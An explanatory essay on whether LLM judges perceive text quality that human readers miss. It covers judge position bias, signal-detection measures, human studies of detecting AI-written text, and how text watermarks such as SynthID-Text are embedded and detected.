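# Whether language models detect differences in text quality that people cannot perceive, and how to test it

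## What would it mean for a model to detect quality that people cannot?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns to write by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. It can also compare texts, for example by choosing the better of two essays. Researchers and companies now use LLMs as judges of essays, scientific papers, job applications and other models' answers. These LLM judges often disagree with people. People usually explain this as error by the judges, but a less common explanation is that a model sometimes detects a merit or fault that human readers miss. Experiments can test whether this ever happens, provided the claim is first stated precisely.

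*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) paired short stories by "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer, with short stories by models that do not. A group of LLM judges and seven human readers compared each pair on five dimensions of psychological depth. The judges favoured the reasoning model's story in 89.0% of 300 comparisons. The readers gave it 58.0% of their votes on the same dimensions and 55.2% of their votes on which story they preferred overall.

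The judges may have found depth that the readers missed, or they may have responded to something else, such as sentence length. Their engagement scores fell as average sentence length rose (a correlation of −0.70), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. But short sentences may be part of what makes a story engaging, so the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. The comparison has no measure of depth other than the opinions of the judges and the readers, who disagree.

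### Three claims in one

The claim that a model detects quality that people cannot combines three claims, each of which needs its own proof. The first is that the model responds to some difference between the texts, so that it reliably picks the same one. The second is that this difference corresponds to a difference in quality, by a standard that does not depend on the model. The third is that people cannot perceive the difference.

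Suppose two versions of a paragraph report the same medical trial, and we judge their quality by correctness. In the sound version, groups of 70 and 50 patients add up to the stated total of 120. In the faulty version, the groups are 70 and 60, but the stated total is still 120. The table lists possible outcomes, including one row for a different pair in which the sums are right in both versions.

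| Result | Model responds | Difference tracks quality | People miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model picks the sound version; readers choose at chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model picks the sound version, and so do readers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two versions differ only in that one has commoner synonyms; the model picks that one, and readers notice nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model and readers both choose at chance between the sound and the faulty version | No | Yes | Yes |

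The synonym case is hard to tell from the case where the whole claim is true, because in both the model confidently prefers one text and readers have no preference. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human evaluators, who did not know who had written each story, found stories by people and by models largely indistinguishable in quality. The LLM judge's scores differed from theirs on all eleven dimensions of creativity and strongly favoured the model-written stories. The researchers attribute this to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text or text from its own family. They may be right, but the scores don't show what the judge responded to, and a judge that detected differences in quality that the evaluators missed could have produced the same gap.

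All three claims also have to be true of the same difference. For example, a model might pick the more successful of two grant proposals 70% of the time by relying on length, while readers manage 50%. Readers can see which proposal is longer, but they don't use that fact in their judgement. A test therefore has to establish whether readers failed to perceive a difference or perceived it but didn't recognise it as a merit.

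### The key in the cask

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) gives a much older example of this kind of detection, retold from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of wine that had an excellent reputation. One called it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other called it good apart from a taste of iron. The company laughed at both. When the cask was empty, they found an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

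The kinsmen said what they tasted before anyone could check, and such specific verdicts were much harder to get right by luck than a plain "good" or "bad". The check did not rely on anyone's palate, so the people who had laughed had to accept it. Hume adds that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had ever emptied the cask, only harder to prove. A model could likewise be right about a text for which no check exists, but its choice alone would give nobody a reason to believe it.

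The key proves that there was leather and iron in the cask, but not that they make wine worse. For that, Hume relies on general rules of taste, which he derives from what pleases or displeases people when they encounter it alone and in a strong form. Hardly anyone enjoys a wine that tastes strongly of leather, so even a faint taste of it counts as a fault. A test with texts also needs a basis for deciding that a detected difference makes a text better or worse.

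### Standards of quality

The simplest standard is correctness, such as whether a proof holds, a program runs, or the patient counts in a study add up. People usually do this checking themselves, with time and tools, so a model that outperforms readers by this standard has normally found errors they missed on a first reading, not errors that people cannot find.

Later success is a standard that doesn't require anyone to judge the text. For example, a record might show which of two research ideas worked when somebody tried them, or which of two advertisements sold more. This recorded fact is an outcome label, and it serves as the answer key. However, success also depends on things outside the text, such as money, timing and the author's name. The label is also not independent of models if they helped decide what succeeded, for instance by choosing which papers people saw.

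A text also affects how well its readers understand it, what they remember and how they act, and these effects are distinct from what readers say they prefer. If quality includes such effects, readers can miss a difference in quality, since a person may understand one of two explanations faster without noticing that it is clearer. The idea of quality that readers cannot perceive would be nearly contradictory only if quality meant stated preference alone.

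Many studies of literary writing use expert taste as the standard. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), for example, tested judges against the majority vote of three professional writers. The choice of people matters a great deal. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing (an MFA) and 516 college-educated general readers compare excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by AI. When the AI text came from prompting alone, the trained readers strongly favoured the human writing on quality: the odds that they picked the AI excerpt were 0.13 to 1. The general readers tended to favour the AI text, with an odds ratio of 1.82. A model that agreed with the trained readers would have detected a difference that most people miss but some people can perceive.

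Finally, a text may be useful to machine readers. A second model may answer more questions correctly from one summary than from another, whatever people think of either. This is a real standard if the summaries are judged by how many questions the second model answers correctly, but it becomes circular if the only measure is how highly one model rates another's writing. This standard also has the weakest connection to what people ordinarily mean by good writing.

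Some studies use none of these and instead treat the author's identity as a proxy for quality. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) removed a section from high-quality published papers, had models write the missing section, and asked LLM judges to compare it with the original. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. The researchers treat this as a failure of the judges, because they expect a good judge to rank expert human writing above a model's. That expectation is reasonable for experts in general, but the preference rates cannot confirm that the expert's version of any particular section was better.

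### How a model shows a preference

A model's preference is a pattern in its output, which researchers can elicit in several ways. The most direct is a pairwise choice. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* gives the model two paragraphs and has it answer "1" or "2" to indicate which is better written. Researchers with access to the model's internal probabilities can also measure how strong the preference is. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) does this by taking the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word and rescaling them to add up to one. The wording of the question also matters. In a pilot for that study, a question with the word "better" worked where one with "creative" had failed.

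A judge can also score one text at a time against a rubric, a list of described grades. Alternatively, a developer can train a reward model, which learns from recorded preferences to give any text a number. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained such models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories with human preference labels. In the common Bradley–Terry form, if two stories receive the numbers r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is preferred is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Although a reward model of this kind learns from readers' choices, it could become more accurate than any single reader because it learns from very many of them.

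The methods disagree. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared them on recorded human preferences about writing. On average, general-purpose LLM judges matched the human choice 53.9% of the time, and reward models matched it 58.2% of the time. Individual models varied widely, and on the English pairs the best reward model reached 81.8%, compared with 68.7% for the best judge. A claim about what "the model" prefers should therefore name the model and say how researchers measured its preference.

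The order of the two texts also affects the choice, sometimes more than their content does. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed three small models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdict failed to reverse when the texts changed places 25.3% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Newer judges differ widely. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a collection of news summaries, swapping the texts made Claude-Haiku-4.5 inconsistent in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever text came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent in only 142 comparisons and favoured the second text much less strongly. Of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, only GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean in either of two conditions. Most of the others favoured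 the second text, and Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first.

If an experimenter always put the human text first, a judge that tends to choose the second text would appear to prefer machine prose. The standard remedy is to show every pair in both orders and combine the answers. This matters most when testing for differences that people cannot perceive, because order effects are strongest when the two texts are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Order also matters when texts are scored one at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found, across six judges and four datasets, that the score shifts with the order of the grades in a rubric and with the order of the criteria. A similar remedy is to rotate the grades so that each appears equally often in each position.

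If a judge gives the same verdict when two texts are shown in the opposite order, that shows only that it responds to the texts. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) tested one judge on 30 pairs of responses. On whether a response had followed its instructions, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders 76.7% of the time and agreed with a human reviewer on 63.3% of pairs. On creative quality, it gave the same verdict in both orders 83.3% of the time but agreed with the reviewer on only 40.0% of pairs, in a test where ties were possible. The sample is small, but a judge can evidently be consistent about something that people do not recognise as quality.

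### Measuring how well a judge tells two texts apart

Asking people whether they see a difference is a poor test of what they can perceive, because some will say yes on a hunch and others only when the difference is obvious. Psychologists therefore use forced choice, in which the judge must pick one of two items even when it feels like guessing. Guessing gives 50% correct, and anything reliably above that is evidence of perception, even if the judge believes they saw no difference. The cognitive-science encyclopedia OECS explains that an error in such a test need not be a guess. A person comparing weights of 20 and 18 grams will sometimes feel the lighter one as heavier, because sensation varies randomly between trials.

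The measure that goes with this picture is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average impressions that two kinds of item make, in units of the random variation around each. Suppose that better texts produce impressions that vary around d′ and worse texts produce impressions that vary around zero, both along a normal curve with a standard deviation of one. The judge picks whichever text makes the stronger impression. The gap between two such impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns a distance along the normal curve into the share of the curve below it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give this relation, and turned round it reads

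d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

where z, the inverse of Φ, turns a share back into a distance.

| Proportion correct | d′ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 1.81 |

The formula assumes that the judge is not biased towards the first or second position. For a judge that is biased, Georgeson's *Sensitivity and Bias* gives d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2. H is how often the judge picks the first text when the first is better, and F is how often it picks the first text when the second is better. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) uses the same expression for people trying to spot doctored photographs.

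The correction can be large. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and otherwise picks the model-written text nine times out of ten. Averaged over both orders, it picks the model-written text only 58% of the time, although its underlying preference is 90%. If the model-written text is the better one in every pair, the simple formula gives a d′ of 0.29. Georgeson's version, with H = 0.98 and F = 0.82, gives about 0.80, which corresponds to an unbiased judge being correct 72% of the time. This is still below 90% because the formula assumes that the bias toward the first text affects every comparison equally, while the imaginary model ignores the texts in some comparisons and reads them in others. Averaging over both orders therefore protects against finding a false preference, but it makes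 a capable judge look weak.

Interpreting a d′ value requires knowing which answers are correct. If the reasoning model's story was deeper in every pair of the fiction study, then the judges, who chose it 89.0% of the time, had a d′ of about 1.73, and the readers, who chose it 58.0% of the time, had a d′ of 0.29. In that case, the judges were much better at detecting depth. If the stories did not differ in depth, the 1.73 measures how strongly the judges responded to features typical of a reasoning model's writing.

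### Who cannot perceive it?

"People cannot perceive the difference" may mean that an ordinary reader, without help or hints, does no better than chance at telling the texts apart. This is the weakest version of the claim, since readers often miss misprints and arithmetic errors. It can still matter in practice, because only ordinary readers see most texts. In a stronger version, experts in the field also fail. The disagreement between trained and general readers over literary prose shows how much the two versions can differ.

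A group of readers may perceive a difference in quality that none of its members can perceive alone. If each reader picks the better text 55% of the time, any one of them is hard to distinguish from someone guessing, but the majority vote of 101 such readers, voting independently, will be right about 84% of the time. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the general readers hardly agreed with one another on writing quality, but as a group they still showed a clear preference. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level, was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. Testing readers one at a time and finding that they all score near 50% therefore doesn't show that people collectively can't perceive the difference.

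Another kind of reader has practised on this particular distinction and been told after each attempt whether the choice was right. If someone's score rises from 50% to 70% after an hour of this feedback, they could already perceive the difference but did not know what to attend to.

The last case is a reader who has had the difference pointed out. Often the reader then sees it at once, as with the patient numbers that do not add up, and had simply overlooked it before. If the reader still cannot tell the versions apart by reading, the difference is imperceptible to that reader in the fullest sense. The reader may still accept that it exists, as the company accepted the key without having tasted iron. These cases cannot be strictly ranked, since a large crowd of ordinary readers may do better or worse than one expert. Researchers who report that "people" missed something therefore have to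 specify which people, and what help they had.

### The human-ceiling assumption

Much of the research on LLM judges assumes that any valid signal of quality in a text would also move human readers, so any preference a model shows beyond theirs must be bias. This human-ceiling assumption rules out hidden quality from the start. Laurito and colleagues, who had models choose between products, papers and films based on human-written or model-written descriptions, state it openly when they say that their human testers' preferences give "a plausible upper limit on genuine quality signals". *Judging the Judges* (2026) builds the assumption into its definition of bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share". To check whether the judges' preference for headings, bullets and bold type might reflect a real gain in readability, two people, one of them the first author, compared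 30 pairs. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version more often than the two people did, and the study counts this as bias.

There are good reasons to use the assumption as a working rule. People write most texts for other people, and if a product description appeals to no buyers, it is not obvious that it has some hidden merit. There is a strong case for treating readers as the final judges of readability in particular. Without some limit of this kind, anyone defending a faulty judge could also claim that it detects quality its critics miss.

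The assumption is less convincing as a general truth. A ceiling based on human preferences depends on whose preferences are used. If the 516 general readers had set it, the preferences of the 28 trained readers would have counted as a bias against AI text. There is little reason to accept the assumption when quality means correctness or later success, because a wrong sum is still wrong even if readers don't mind it. A small panel can also miss differences that a larger one would find. And when people are allowed to answer that they have no preference, as in Laurito and colleagues' study, they will sometimes do so despite weakly perceiving a difference that a forced choice would reveal.

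Laurito and colleagues treat the assumption as tentative, not as true by definition. They call their comparison with 13 human research assistants a preliminary "sanity check" and acknowledge that their design cannot rule out valid signals in prose style. A set of text pairs would refute the assumption if one text in each pair were better by an independent standard, a model picked that text in both orders, and a specified group of people, forced to choose, did no better than chance.

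## How well do people perceive differences between texts?

Most experiments on how readers perceive machine-written text ask them whether a person or a model wrote it. Fewer ask which of two texts is better. Success at one task doesn't imply success at the other. A reader may recognise words that models use often without thinking the article is any worse, or may prefer the clearer of two explanations without realising that a model wrote it. Studies that ask who wrote a text are still relevant to whether people miss differences in quality, because they show how much a group's score depends on who the readers are, what they read and what the experimenter asks them.

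### Naming the source

Experience with LLMs makes a large difference to how well people distinguish machine-written text from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected 150 non-fiction articles from American newspapers and magazines and had models write 150 counterparts with the same titles and subtitles and similar lengths. Readers labelled each article as human or machine-written, rated their confidence and explained their decision. They received no training or feedback.

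Four readers who did not use LLMs for writing labelled the first 60 articles. They called 56.7% of the machine-written articles machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. When texts appear one at a time, d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), which is about 0.1 here, but these readers' confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5. Five readers who often used LLMs for writing caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.2. These five went on to read all 300 articles, including some that had been paraphrased or "humanized" to make them harder to detect, and their majority vote was wrong about one article.

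The inexperienced readers noticed features of the texts but often misinterpreted them. They took any unusual word as a sign of a machine, and they expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the opposite is true. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". These five readers are a small and unusual group, because the researchers found one who did extremely well and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. They were experts in what LLMs produce, which doesn't necessarily make them experts in good writing.

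Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also looked for the upper limit of human detection, in nine languages. Their 19 readers were students and researchers in language technology, each working in a native language, and they usually saw a human text and a machine text side by side. Average accuracy was 87.6%, ranging from 50.1% for tweets in Arabic dialects and 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% for several sets of news. Text from more capable models was not always harder to detect. One Italian reader identified the human news story 88% of the time when the other story came from a small Italian model, and 100% of the time when it came from GPT-4o.

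Some of that accuracy came from features that have little to do with prose. The machine texts often contained bullet points and formatting symbols, while many human texts were plain blocks, perhaps only because of how they were collected and converted. The readers then wrote new prompts telling the models to avoid such giveaways and include concrete details. Their average accuracy on the new texts fell to 72.5%.

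A score near 50% can hide a bias toward one answer, as it did with the Arabic tweets. The reader saw the tweets one at a time and judged 81.3% of the human tweets in Gulf dialect to be human, but also 71.3% of the machine-written ones. The reader mostly tended to answer "human" and could only slightly tell the two kinds apart (d′ of about 0.3). A forced choice between a human tweet and a machine-written one would have removed the effect of this bias.

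### A null result with few human texts

Contrary to Wang and colleagues, the JudgeGPT study concludes that people cannot tell machine text from human text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) analysed 2,318 judgments of short pieces of news by 1,054 people, who rated each piece on one slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and another from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". On the first slider, the average ratings for human and machine text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and the ratings for all six models fell near the middle of the scale.

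The study has too little data to support that conclusion. About 98% of the pieces were machine-written, because the study was mainly designed to compare models. If human pieces also made up about 2% of the judgments, there were only about 46 judgments of human text. The margin of error on the difference is then about ±0.29 standard deviations, so the true difference could be as large as 0.33. If that is treated as a d′, a reader would pick the human text from a pair about 59% of the time. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The study says each participant judged at least five pieces, but 1,054 participants would then have made at least 5,270 judgments, which is more than the study reports.

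In the same study, people who said they knew more about fake news identified sources more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). This may reflect suspicion more than perception, because nearly every text was machine-written and anyone inclined to answer "machine" would score well. The imbalance also makes the study weak evidence that ordinary readers can't identify the source. The study by Russell and colleagues also suggests that they can't, but it included only four inexperienced readers.

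### What feedback changes

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of ordinary readers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They had GPT-4o continue Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs, and paired each continuation with the original author's, both cut to about 100 words. The 254 participants, mostly university-educated, each saw 17 pairs and tried to pick the text that a person had written. Some were told whether each answer was right.

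Without feedback, participants were right 55.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 58.7%). With feedback, they were right 65.1% of the time (62.4% to 67.8%). These accuracies correspond to d′ values of 0.19 and 0.55. The 65.1% includes the early trials, before participants had learned much, so it probably understates how well they could tell by the end. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group and didn't reliably change in the other group. No one told participants which features to look for, so they could perceive something useful in 100 words of text, and part of what they lacked was knowing which kind of writer it indicated.

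Participants also said which text in each pair was easier to read. In both groups, they chose the machine's text about 70% of the time. So people who did barely better than chance at picking the human text responded quite consistently to a difference between the same two texts when asked about readability. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, which was wrong for most pairs. Feedback weakened this assumption but did not remove it.

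A few participants without feedback were wrong most of the time. A score too low to be bad luck is evidence that the person perceives a difference, because someone who can't distinguish the texts wouldn't be consistently wrong. Reversing that person's answers would make most of them correct. Participants with feedback were most accurate when they were most certain, but those without feedback did worse than chance when they were most certain.

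Frequent use of AI did not predict accuracy in this study. This seems to conflict with the result for frequent users in English, but the two studies measured different things. Milička and colleagues asked people how often they used language models for any purpose, and showed them very short texts. Russell and colleagues selected people who edited or wrote with language models, and gave them whole articles.

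### Judging quality

Judgments of quality have no answer key, so researchers usually study them by measuring how much readers agree. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports kappas of 0.08 for general readers and 0.41 for trained readers. If readers choose the two options about equally often, two general readers pick the same excerpt 54% of the time and two trained readers about 70% of the time.

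Agreement limits how accurate readers can be, if we assume that they all apply the same standard and make independent errors. Let each reader pick the better text with probability p. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 54% then gives a p of about 64%, and an agreement of 70% gives a p of about 82%. On this assumption, general readers perceive literary quality weakly and trained readers perceive it fairly well. But general readers may perceive the excerpts well and still agree little because they want different things from a story, and trained readers may agree more because their courses taught them the same taste. The agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations or show which group is right when the two disagree. To find out which group is right, a study needs an outcome that neither group controls, as in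 experiments where experts forecast which research ideas will work.

Wang and colleagues asked ten of their readers to choose among a human text, a machine text from the original prompt, a machine text from the improved prompt, and none of these. The readers preferred the human text in about half of the cases. On the material where they had been less good at naming the source, they preferred one of the machine texts in at least two thirds of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that people lean towards machine text when they can't identify it. However, two of the three texts were machine-written, so someone choosing a text at random would also pick a machine text two thirds of the time. A share close to that would show no preference, and the human text's share of one half is well above the one third expected by chance.

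For Russian news, the reader who identified the source perfectly preferred the human articles, while two less accurate readers preferred the machine ones. The researchers suggest that people favour a text once they recognise that a human wrote it. Alternatively, the most accurate reader may have noticed that the machine articles were generic and lacked detail, and both identified and disliked them for that reason. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change who readers think wrote a text without changing the text. Recognising human writing did not always lead readers to prefer it. On emotional questions from a Chinese question-and-answer site, three of four readers preferred the machine's replies, partly because some of the human replies were mean-spirited.

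### Do the eyes register more than the reader reports?

A reader might process a better text differently without being able to say that it is better. Eye-tracking is one way to look for this, since people pause longer and go back more often when a text is hard. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, recorded the eye movements of 38 students reading from a set of 39 model-written answers that averaged 65 words. Each student read up to 15 pairs and rated which text in each pair was better. The answers came from an existing collection that included other people's preferences.

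The researchers tried to predict those earlier preferences. One predictor, how unexpected the words were to the language model LLaMA-7B, accounted for 9.2% of the variation in preference scores on data held back from fitting. Adding three measures of gaze (time spent per unit of screen area, total time with the eyes at rest, and number of backward jumps) raised this to 12.5%. The gain is real but small, and its meaning is unclear. The researchers had predicted that readers would spend less time per unit of area on better texts, but found the reverse. Longer texts also tend to produce more backward jumps and a higher total of unexpectedness, so some of the predictive power may come from length.

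The students' own ratings matched the earlier preferences 80% of the time, so they probably contained far more information about those preferences than the students' gaze did. To show that gaze reflects quality that readers don't report, the researchers would have had to test whether adding gaze improved a prediction that already included the ratings. They did not report such a test. Gaze did help predict the ratings themselves, raising accuracy on strong preferences from 60.1% to 63.9%, which suggests that gaze and ratings carry some of the same information. Moreover, the main analysis tried to predict other people's preferences, so even a better prediction would not have revealed quality that people in general can't perceive.

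### Choosing correctly while feeling that one is guessing

The clearest evidence here that people can respond to a difference without being aware of it comes from pictures. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) worked with adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. They made two versions of one photograph, say of a vase. Networks tended to classify one version as a cat and the other as a truck, although both still plainly looked like a vase to a person. Participants saw both versions for as long as they liked and had to choose the more cat-like one.

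The smallest alteration changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The 389 participants chose the version that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials, reliably above chance. A neural network not used to make the images chose it on 85.3% of trials. These rates correspond to a d′ of 0.07 for people and about 1.5 for the network. In some blocks the participants had to choose the more truck-like version instead, and their choices shifted accordingly, so they can't simply have been choosing the sharper or less distorted picture.

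Elsayed and Mozer (2024), two of the researchers, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically reported feeling that their choice was arbitrary. They don't say how many felt this way, and feeling that a choice is arbitrary is not quite the same as seeing no difference. Even so, participants could evidently feel they were guessing and still choose slightly better than chance.

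*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined earlier claims that people and networks interpret such images alike, and found that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and between images. With better controls, the agreement fell almost to chance, and what remained seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. The 2023 experiments avoid much of this problem by comparing two versions of the same picture, but the effect they found is tiny.

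How far this applies to writing is uncertain. A change to a text replaces letters or words that a reader can see, so text has no direct equivalent of altering every pixel in an image by an invisible amount. A reader can still fail to notice the effect of many small changes in word choice or rhythm, and might prefer one version without knowing why.

### Many weak readers together

In the earlier example, 101 independent readers are each right 55% of the time. On average, 55.55 of them are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or 5.0. The majority is right when at least 51 readers are right. The cut-off between 50 and 51 lies 1.01 standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 84% of the time.

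The benefit of adding readers depends mostly on their errors being independent. Readers who share a habit or a misconception tend to be wrong about the same texts, so additional readers mostly repeat others' errors. The table shows how often the majority is right when each reader is still right 55% of the time but any two readers' correctness is correlated. The figures use a normal approximation.

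| Correlation between readers | 1 reader | 101 readers | 1,001 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 66% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 62% | 62% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 removes most of the benefit, and recruiting another 900 readers barely helps. A correlation that low would be hard to notice in a small study.

When readers all rely on the same misleading cue, their majority vote can be less accurate than a single reader. Suppose that the human text is easier to read in 30% of pairs, and that readers are right in 85% of those pairs but only 42% of the rest because they expect human writing to be more readable. These figures roughly follow the estimates by Milička and colleagues for readers without feedback. Each reader is then right 55% of the time overall. But if the readers agree on which text is easier, the majority vote of 101 readers is almost always right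 in the first 30% of pairs and almost always wrong in the rest, so it is right only about 34% of the time.

Combining readers' judgments works best when the readers rely on different cues. In the study by Russell and colleagues, one of the five experienced readers missed all 30 "humanized" articles because they trusted signs of informality too much. The other four each caught 87% to 100% of the articles, and the majority vote caught all 30. If the readers' errors were independent, the majority vote would be expected to catch about 97%, so there is no sign that the other readers shared the mistake.

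### What a score at chance establishes

A score near 50% is informative only if it comes from enough choices. With 100 choices, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a group that scores 50% might have a true accuracy of 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an ability as weak as the 52% in the picture experiment, a study needs about 4,900 choices. A small study that finds "no significant difference from chance" often shows only that readers are not very good at the task.

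A group can also average 50% even if its readers perceive the difference. If half of the readers are right 65% of the time, and the other half rely on the same feature but read it the wrong way round and are right 35% of the time, the group scores 50%. Individual scores can distinguish these readers from people who are only guessing. Over 100 choices each, people who are guessing should mostly score between 40% and 60%, whereas these readers would cluster around 35% and 65%. A study that reports only the group average can't rule out this possibility.

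With enough choices and no such split, a score at chance shows that these readers, without help, do no better than guessing on this question about these texts. That is enough for some practical purposes. For example, an editor who relies on such readers to catch a certain kind of fault will miss it. The score doesn't show that the readers would remain at chance after feedback, that more experienced readers would do no better, or that a large group could not succeed by voting. Each of those stronger claims needs a test designed for it.

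Readers may perceive differences in quality even when they can't identify a text's source better than chance. The Czech participants could barely tell which text was human, yet they had a clear and fairly consistent view of which was easier to read. Showing that a model perceives differences in quality that people miss therefore requires testing people on quality itself.

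## Can text carry information that machines pick up and readers miss?

Text can carry information that machines recover and readers do not notice. In the clearest cases, someone put the information there on purpose, so researchers know what it is and can check whether a machine has found it. None of this information is about quality, so these cases show at most that a machine could detect differences in quality that readers miss.

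A machine can pick up hidden information in several ways. A dedicated detector can calculate a particular statistic of a text. A model can absorb a pattern during training that changes its later behaviour. A model can also read a text and use what it finds in its answer, as an LLM judge does. Success in one of these ways doesn't imply success in another.

### A mark that only a key reveals

A statistical watermark is a pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words in order to recognise the model's text later. LLMs write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The watermark makes this draw depend on a secret key. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe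 the version that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, called SynthID-Text:

1. A program combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a number, the seed.
2. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate token. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
3. The program draws two tokens according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if they tie.
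4. Winners of such matches meet in further rounds with fresh scores. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.
5. To check a text later, a detector with the same key recalculates the scores of its tokens and averages them.

Suppose there is only one round, and "big" and "large" each have a probability of 50%. If the key gives "big" a 1 and "large" a 0, "big" wins unless both draws produce "large", so its probability rises to 75%. If the preceding four words are different, the scores may be reversed. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its original 50%, so readers have no favoured word to notice.

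The detector combines many scores because the watermark raises each one only slightly on average. In a text without the watermark, the scores average 0.5. At a choice like the one above, the winning word's score averages 0.625, because it averages 0.5 when the two draws agree and 0.75 when they differ. Over 20 such choices, the excess of 0.125 is only 1.1 times the standard deviation of an unmarked text's average, a gap that chance often produces. Over 200 choices, it is 3.5 times the standard deviation. Where one token is nearly certain, both draws produce it, so its score does not help distinguish watermarked text from unmarked text.

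Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, independently tested the public version of SynthID-Text. They had two open models answer 500 prompts with and without the watermark. The detector scored a randomly chosen watermarked answer higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 78% of the time for one model and 82% for the other. In a forced choice, those rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.1 and 1.3. With false positives limited to 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. It performed barely better than chance on computer code, which leaves less choice about the next token.

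### How people and LLM judges rate watermarked text

Dathathri and colleagues report that Google sent a random share of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared user ratings. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

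*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a watermark from Meta that switches at random between two keys. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, people perceived no difference in quality. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models based on SynthID-Text. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company promises that readers will not be able to tell marked text from unmarked text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company has not released matching texts with and without the mark.

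These ratings don't measure whether people can perceive the watermark, because Gemini users rated single responses as good or bad and nobody asked them which of two texts had the mark. The better reason to think that readers can't perceive it is how the watermark is constructed. Sander and colleagues explain that, without the key, the numbers that steer the choice of words are indistinguishable from random ones. The equal ratings are also unsurprising, because this construction leaves the average quality of single responses unchanged.

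An LLM judge without the key is in the same position as a reader. Nemecek and colleagues had a judge from another model family compare the marked and unmarked answers in both orders. It rated most pairs a tie, and its overall win rate for the marked text was 0.501 on one model and 0.515 on the other, neither distinguishable from 0.5. The detector found the watermark in these same answers through a short calculation with the key, which requires no understanding of language.

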